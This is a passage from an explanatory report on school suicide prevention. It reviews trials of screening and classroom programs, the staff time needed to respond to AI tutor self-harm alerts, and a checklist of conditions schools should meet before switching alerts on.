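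After a year, 0.70% of students in the classroom program had attempted suicide, compared with 1.51% in the control schools, or about one fewer student for every 120 who took the program. The program cut the odds of an attempt by about half (odds ratio 0.45, 95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.85), and severe suicidal thoughts fell by a similar amount. Neither professional screening nor staff training produced a significant reduction.

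The trial was a poor test of whether screening finds students who are already suicidal, so it doesn't show that screening failed. The researchers excluded from this comparison anyone who had ever attempted suicide or had severe suicidal thoughts in the two weeks before the trial began. They also offered emergency interviews to suicidal students in every school, including the control schools. The trial therefore tested whether broad mental health screening prevents new suicidal behavior, and any such effect was apparently too small to detect. An AI alert, by contrast, is mainly supposed to find students who are in trouble now.

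The American program Signs of Suicide combines teaching with self-screening. *Evaluating the SOS suicide prevention program* (Aseltine, James and colleagues, 2007) studied 4,133 students in nine high schools. Over two days, students watched a video and learned to acknowledge a friend's warning signs, show that they care and tell a responsible adult. They also filled in a short depression questionnaire, scored it themselves and kept the result private. Students with high scores were advised to seek help right away.

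Three months later, 3.0% of these students said they had attempted suicide since the program, compared with 4.5% of students whose classes hadn't had it yet. But the program didn't lead students to seek more help. About 9% in each group had been treated for depression or suicidal thoughts, and just under a fifth had talked with an adult about such feelings. The two groups also didn't differ significantly in suicidal thoughts.

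If the drop in attempts is real, it happened without more students reaching an adult. Perhaps students who had learned the material were better at coping with a crisis, or their friends were better at helping. Students may also have been less willing to admit an attempt after two days of lessons on the subject. Aseltine and colleagues doubt this, because earlier prevention programs rarely seemed to work even though their students had the same reason to give the expected answers. The follow-up was short, and nobody can separate the effect of the video from that of the private questionnaire.

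Still, the best results on suicide attempts come from programs that did not need to share any student's name. The overview *The effects of interventions preventing self-harm and suicide in children and adolescents* finds moderately certain evidence that school programs prevent suicidal thoughts and attempts in the short term, but lists the benefits and harms of screening as unknown. If a district has to choose between paying for an alert system and a good classroom program, the evidence is better for the classroom program. It could do both, since alerts often come with a tutor the district is buying anyway, but responding to them costs money.

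### Why the Task Force recommends one kind of screening

The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) grades preventive care, and most insurers must cover whatever gets an A or a B. Its *Depression and Suicide Risk in Children and Adolescents* (2022) gives a B to screening everyone aged 12 to 18 for major depression, but an "I", for insufficient evidence, to screening children and adolescents for suicide risk. The "I" means that the panel couldn't tell whether the benefits outweigh the harms, which include unnecessary referrals, anxiety and stigma after a false positive, so the grade isn't advice against screening.

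*Screening for Depression and Suicide Risk in Children and Adolescents*, the evidence review behind the statement, by Viswanathan, Wallace and colleagues, found no trial showing that teenagers screened for either condition end up healthier than unscreened ones. For both grades, the panel therefore had to consider separately whether the tests find the right people and whether treatment helps them.

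For depression, there was qualified support for both the accuracy of screening questionnaires and the benefit of treatment. Seven studies measured accuracy, and some questionnaires did reasonably well. Thirteen treatment trials showed that therapy and medication ease symptoms.

For suicide risk, the evidence for both steps is weak. Viswanathan and colleagues found one adequate study of accuracy, with 580 young people at risk of dropping out of high school. The questionnaire identified about nine in ten of those at risk of suicide but also flagged 40% of those who weren't. If 4.2% of students were suicidal, as in SEYLE, only about 9% of the students it flagged would be. Sixteen trials tested treatments, and pooled results from four of them showed a small improvement in hopelessness. The panel couldn't say whether that means fewer attempts. The trials enrolled teenagers already known to be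 at risk, so they don't show whether treatment helps those identified only by a questionnaire.

SHIELD doesn't fill this gap, because it measured whether students started treatment, while the review covered effects on health, such as symptoms, attempts and deaths.

The "I" rating covers young people with no recognized signs of suicide risk, and the panel was considering screening in doctors' offices. Its doubts are relevant to a tutor that asks every ninth grader about suicide, but not to one responding to a student who has typed that they want to die, because that is a recognized sign.

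Other experts favor screening. According to MDedge, a medical news site, the American Academy of Pediatrics and the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention have published a blueprint with experts from the National Institute of Mental Health. It recommends screening everyone aged 12 and over for suicide risk, and children aged 8 to 11 when a clinician sees a reason. The blueprint's supporters and the Task Force are looking at much the same evidence, but the supporters are readier to act when a test is inexpensive and a missed case could be fatal, while the Task Force requires evidence of net benefit first.

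The Task Force seems unlikely to change its position soon. According to AcademyHealth's *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026), the panel met in November 2026 to consider recommendations for the first time since March 2025, after canceled meetings and firings. It discussed cervical cancer, alcohol use and depression around childbirth. AcademyHealth didn't list youth suicide screening among the topics. Half of the panel's 16 members are new. They joined in September, according to HHS's *Secretary Kennedy Announces New Appointments to U.S. Preventive Services Task Force* (2026).

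### Whether screening saves lives

No trial appears to have shown that school screening reduces suicide deaths, and none of the trials here could have, because such deaths are so rare. No student in SEYLE's main trial died by suicide. To reliably detect a program that cut deaths in half, researchers would need to follow about 750,000 students per group for a year.

Suicide attempts are common enough to study, but a trial would have to be very large to detect the effect screening is likely to have on them. If 6% of students in SHIELD's screened grades attempted suicide that year, as in CDC's latest survey, that would be about 390 students. Even if all 45 extra students who started treatment would otherwise have attempted suicide, and treatment prevented every attempt, attempts would have fallen by only about 12%. The real effect through treatment must have been much smaller, and detecting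 even a 12% fall would take about 17,000 students in each group.

Screening could also help in ways other than treatment. A counselor's visit might get a student through the week, or a parent might start paying closer attention, and SHIELD's count of treatment starts would miss both. To detect these benefits, researchers would have to ask the students themselves months later, and none of the screening trials has done that on a large enough scale.

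## What staff and response an alert requires

Like the SHIELD teams after their screening, a school that receives an alert has a student's name and a duty to respond. But the SHIELD teams chose the day they screened, while an alert can come when staff are busy or the school is closed.

Professional bodies have written detailed instructions for responding to a concern about a student, mostly assuming that a teacher or friend raised it. The American School Counselor Association's *Information-Gathering Tool*, revised in March 2026, guides counselors through talking with the student, calling the parents and following up. The *Intervention in Schools Toolkit* (2026) from the Jason Foundation, a US suicide prevention charity, supplies many of the forms.

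### Reading the alert and finding the student

An alert sent at 9 a.m. to a teacher who is in class until noon may go unread for three hours. A school needs a named person whose job leaves time to check alerts, and a backup for when that person is out sick.

The reader then looks at the recent conversation, not only the flagged line. Asking the English teacher may reveal that the whole class is writing monologues for Juliet. If doubt remains, someone has to see the student in person. EdSurge reports that Brittani Phillips, the Florida counselor who receives alerts from the Alongside chatbot, takes aside the boys who type alarming things as a joke and watches whether their body language changes when she brings it up.

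If the message looks real, the counselor talks with the student that day. The American School Counselor Association's sample wording closely fits the student with the essay. In it, a counselor explains that a teacher passed on the student's English paper about thinking of dying every day, thanks the student for writing it, and says why they need to know more. The counselor also says the student did nothing wrong and isn't in trouble, explains the limits of confidentiality, and asks directly about suicide. After an AI alert, the counselor should add that software flagged the message, or the student may suspect a friend of telling.

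An adult should stay with the student until a parent, an emergency responder or a licensed professional takes over, or until the concern turns out to be unfounded. This rule is sensible but uses a lot of staff time. If the student's mother can't leave work until five, an adult has to sit with the student all afternoon.

### Assessing the danger

The Jason Foundation provides a short version of the Columbia scale and SAFE-T, a five-step guide to assessing suicide risk. Both give staff a fixed set of questions about thoughts, plans and past attempts, so a tired counselor doesn't forget one.

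Guidance differs on what to do with the answers. On a form in the South Dakota Department of Education's *South Dakota K-12 Schools Guide to Prevent Suicide Toolkit*, staff mark the student's risk as low, medium or high. The American School Counselor Association warns that such levels are hard to measure accurately and can't predict with certainty what a student will do. The two positions are compatible if staff use the level only to decide how fast to act. Treating "low" as a prediction and sending the student back to class with no further plan is dangerous.

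Alongside's chatbot does part of the assessment. According to *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth*, when the company's software detects possible risk, the chatbot asks the student whether it understood correctly. If the student says no, one of the company's clinicians reviews the chat within 24 hours. If the student confirms something severe, the chatbot gives them a questionnaire such as the Columbia scale, refers them to a hotline such as 988 and helps them write a safety plan. Meanwhile, school staff get an email and a text message.

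Having the bot question the student first should prevent many false alarms and give the counselor more to work with than one worrying sentence. But the American School Counselor Association tells counselors not to have students read and answer the questions alone, and a frightened student who taps "no" could wait a day before anyone checks. The bot's questions are a reasonable way to gather information at 9 p.m., as long as a counselor asks them again in person.

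### The plan, the parents and the referral

The counselor and the student then write a safety plan. The usual model is the Stanley-Brown plan, a short list of the student's warning signs, things that help, people to contact and ways to make their surroundings safer. The association calls this a support plan and suggests giving copies to the family, the school and outside providers.

When a school calls parents about a student's suicide risk, the counselor first tells them that their child is under supervision, then asks what they have noticed at home and urges them to get the child a medical or mental health evaluation. The counselor also asks whether the student has access to anything dangerous at home and explains how to lock it away or remove it. The association cites research in which people who received spoken advice on safe storage were three times as likely to make changes as those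 who didn't. Parents who don't seem to take the call seriously should get another call soon.

A referral can fail without the school noticing. In SHIELD, many of the students whose teams recommended help never started it. The Jason Foundation has forms for vetting local mental health providers in advance and for releasing information. Without a signed release, a therapist generally can't tell the school whether the student came, so the counselor has to rely on the family. With or without a release, someone should schedule a check, perhaps a week after the referral, to find out whether care has begun.

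### The hours a screening takes

At SHIELD's rates, screening a school of 1,000 students would identify 159 of them. If a talk, a call home and the paperwork take an hour and a half per student, that is about 240 hours, or six weeks of one counselor's time.

Counselors do not have six weeks free for this work. *State of the Profession 2025* (2026), an American School Counselor Association survey of more than 6,000 school counselors, found that they spent an average of 27% of their time on counseling, or about 11 hours of a 40-hour week. The association's *ASCA Releases Updated Student-to-School-Counselor Ratio Data* (2026) reports a national average of 371 students per counselor. At that ratio, a school of 1,000 would have 2.7 counselors, with about 29 hours of counseling time a week between them. The 159 students would take up all of that time for eight weeks.

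Counselors are much scarcer for younger students than for older ones. In the 35 states that report the figures separately, high schools have 195 to 224 students per counselor, within the recommended 250, while elementary and middle schools have 571 to 694. The same screening would take up all the counseling time for four to five weeks in a high school and for 13 to 15 weeks in a middle school. School psychologists might share the work, but they are even scarcer. *A Third of Public Schools Require Mental Health Screenings. Then What Happens?* (Langreo, 2025) gives an average of 1,065 students per psychologist, against a recommended 500.

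There seems to be no national figure for how long referred students wait for treatment. The closest substitute is a survey in *Screening for Mental Health Problems in US Public Schools* (Cantor, McBain and colleagues, 2025), for which RAND, a nonprofit research organization, questioned 1,019 public school principals in October 2024. About 31% said their district required mental health screening. 41% said it was hard to make sure that students with anxiety or depression got appropriate care, while 38% said it was easy. Principals may not know how often students fail to get care, so the problem could be worse than these figures suggest. The survey also didn't ask about suicide risk, for which a delay matters more.

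While a student waits, the school has to look after them. SHIELD's teams confirmed a need for follow-up in about 36 of every 1,000 students screened. If each of those students waits six weeks and sees a counselor for half an hour a week, that adds 108 counselor hours per 1,000 students screened. Langreo quotes Kelly Vaillancourt Strobach of the National Association of School Psychologists as saying she has heard from district leaders who would love to screen but don't want to tell parents that their child has a problem the school can't help with.

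### The hours a stream of alerts takes

Alerts from an AI tutor spread the work over the year, which helps, but the total depends heavily on the number of false alarms. Suppose 1,000 students each send the tutor 500 messages in a 36-week school year, and one message in 10,000 shows real risk. If the software catches 90% of those, it finds 45. Each takes an hour and a half of staff time, and a reader can clear a false alarm in 15 minutes.

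| Harmless messages wrongly flagged | Alerts a year | Staff hours a year | Staff hours a school week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 80 | 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 545 | 193 | 5 |
| 1 in 100 | 5,045 | 1,318 | 37 |

Every row is based on the same 45 genuine messages. In the last row, handling alerts would take more than the 29 hours a week that an average school's counselors have for counseling. The middle row looks manageable only because someone can dismiss a false alarm by reading it. If the school requires staff to call in every flagged student, 545 alerts would take about 818 hours, or 23 hours a week.

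Phillips's experience is closest to the first row. She had 19 severe alerts among 393 users by February, which would come to roughly 80 a year for 1,000 users. She is responsible for about 360 students, and one committed person can handle three or so severe alerts a month. She also credits the chatbot with handling the "small fires", such as breakups, so that she can spend her time on students near a crisis. However, EdSurge's *Students’ AI Chats Reveal Their Largest Stressors* (2025) reports that Alongside classed 2% of all its conversations as high risk, and that about 38% of the students in them admitted to suicidal thoughts. If her students used the chatbot more, she would have to spend many more evenings on the phone.

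Schools could find some of the hours without hiring anyone. Counselors in the association's survey spent 13% of their time on tasks that aren't school counseling, and complained of coordinating tests and covering classes. In the school of 1,000, that is about 14 hours a week, nearly three times the hours in the middle row, but someone else would have to run the tests.

### Nights and weekends

Phillips's severe alert about an eighth grader came around 7 p.m. Students do homework in the evening, when an AI tutor is most likely to be the only one they are talking to.

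If 40% of the 545 alerts arrive outside school hours, that is about six a week. With 2.7 counselors, each would be on call roughly every third week, through every evening, night and weekend. If a district of 10,000 students pooled its 27 counselors, each would be on call for only one or two weeks a year, but the one on duty would get about 60 alerts that week. Handling them would take more than 20 hours, on top of the counselor's normal job. A district of that size needs to pay people to cover nights, either its own staff or an outside service.

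Quick access at night can also weaken privacy. According to the New West Record, the monitoring company Gaggle said its links to flagged material have to open without a login for 72 hours because emergency contacts often get alerts on their phones late at night.

*Schools Let AI Spy on Kids with Hopes of Preventing Suicide*, an essay for TIME by Paige, Boudreaux and Ayer (2024), reports from interviews that many schools automatically forward suicide risk alerts to local police on weekends and holidays, when no staff are there to review them. Interviews can't show what share of schools do this. From the school's point of view, forwarding the alerts gets help to a student quickly. But in the example above, about 200 of the 218 out-of-hours alerts would be false alarms, so officers would mostly be visiting students who were in no danger. Forwarding only the most severe alerts would reduce these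 visits, though the software would still determine which students the police visited.

Police officers are sometimes the only people who can reach a student in time. Phillips called them about the eighth grader after seeing the alert and judging that they were needed, which is very different from an alert sending them automatically.

### What schools do with alerts

The most thorough study of how schools respond to alerts is *Artificial Intelligence-Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (2024), which Lynsay Ayer, Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND first published in 2023. They interviewed school staff, health care providers, parents and advocates about monitoring software like Gaggle's, rather than AI tutors.

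The interviews gave some support to schools that use these alerts. K-12 Dive reports that staff described cases in which an alert identified a student at imminent risk whom the school's other programs would have missed. One superintendent made the same point about students no one had yet identified as at risk.

But the researchers also heard of alerts that led to punishment. A teacher told them about a student with a mental health problem whom the school suspended instead of sending to a counselor. Phillips says other monitoring tools her district has used also steered students toward discipline. In RAND's *Equity and Social Policy* (2024), Jessica Welburn Paige, another of the study's lead authors, describes LGBTQ students who had to explain their searches to administrators and were outed as a result. These accounts don't show how common such outcomes are, and no study had followed flagged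 students to find out. That is a good reason for schools to track outcomes, including false alarms, discipline and police involvement, as RAND advises. RAND's recommendations, as listed in District Administration, a magazine for school leaders, also include a consistent process for responding and limited reliance on the police.

In an interview quoted by Newsday, Boudreaux said that sending more alerts won't improve suicide prevention if there aren't enough mental health counselors.

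### An alert that nobody reads

No court seems to have ruled on an unread AI alert, but an alert leaves unusually clear evidence of when a school had notice of a student's danger. If a student is hurt on Sunday after an alert on Friday, the family's lawyer can find out when the school received the email and perhaps when someone opened it. Parents who had heard that the school watches for signs of suicide could also argue that they relied on it and watched their child less closely.

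A school can reduce the risk by responding to alerts and keeping good records of what it did. South Dakota's form has a line for each step from the student conference to the referral, with the date and who was present. The Future of Privacy Forum (2021), a think tank, advises schools to decide how they will respond to alerts before they acquire the technology. That is the right order, but a tutor bought for algebra can easily come with alerts already turned on.

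### Whether some warning beats none

Defenders of alerts can say that an understaffed school is still better off with an imperfect warning than with none. The best statistical support is *A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends*, which compared 65 US counties where schools had used the Beacon monitoring software for a sustained period with 1,236 control counties. The two groups had similar youth suicide rates before the pandemic, but in 2021 and 2022 rates were 26.4% lower in the Beacon counties. The difference remained after adjustments for region and demographics.

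That would be an enormous effect for software that reads school accounts. Apart from SEYLE's classroom program, hardly anything schools have tried has done as well in a controlled trial, and those trials counted attempts rather than deaths. Districts that pay for monitoring year after year probably differ from others in money, staff and concern about suicide, and some may have expanded counseling at the same time. The researchers say their design limits any conclusion about cause. Even if Beacon did save lives, people presumably kept answering the alerts in the counties that kept using it, so the result is little evidence of what would happen in schools where nobody answers them.

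An alert can also do more harm than good by taking staff time away from other students. In the middle row of the table, staff spend 125 hours a year clearing false alarms, enough time for about 83 conversations of an hour and a half each with students who came to the counselor or whose teachers were worried. Losing those conversations would matter, because usual referral in SHIELD brought a higher share of students into treatment than screening did. Between the lost conversations and the students who stop confiding in the tutor because of the alerts, an understaffed school could easily end up helping fewer people.

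An alert can help a student in immediate danger, but only if a person reads it in time. A tutor without alerts can still reply kindly and give the student the 988 number. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Education Week (2026) that school mental health apps can be a helpful part of students' support but "can't be the only part".

### Before switching alerts on

A school should meet the conditions below before it turns on alerts. Flint and Playlab don't let schools turn off self-harm alerts, so schools that use them should meet the conditions before students get accounts.

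- Two named people, a reader and a deputy, cover every hour in which the school has told students that someone is reading. Outside those hours, the tutor tells students plainly that nobody at school will see their message until a stated time and gives them the 988 number.
- The reader has training in suicide risk and can see the recent conversation.
- A trained person talks with the student the same day, and the school has written down which assessment tool and safety plan that person will use.
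- Staff know when to call parents and when to call child protective services instead.
- No alert goes to the police automatically. A person reads it first and calls them only if the danger looks immediate and no safer help can arrive in time.
- Nobody uses a self-harm alert to discipline a student.
- The district has estimated the hours from a few weeks of its own alerts, including nights, and has taken other duties off the people who will do the work.
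- Counselors have a list of providers who are taking new patients, know roughly how long the wait is, and see the student every week until treatment starts.
- Students and parents know who reads alerts and what usually happens next, as the American Academy of Pediatrics also recommends.
- Once a term, someone counts the alerts, the false alarms, the students seen the same day, those who began treatment, and any cases that involved police or discipline.
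- The school has tested the system by sending itself a made-up alert at nine on a Friday night and timing how long it took for a person to respond.
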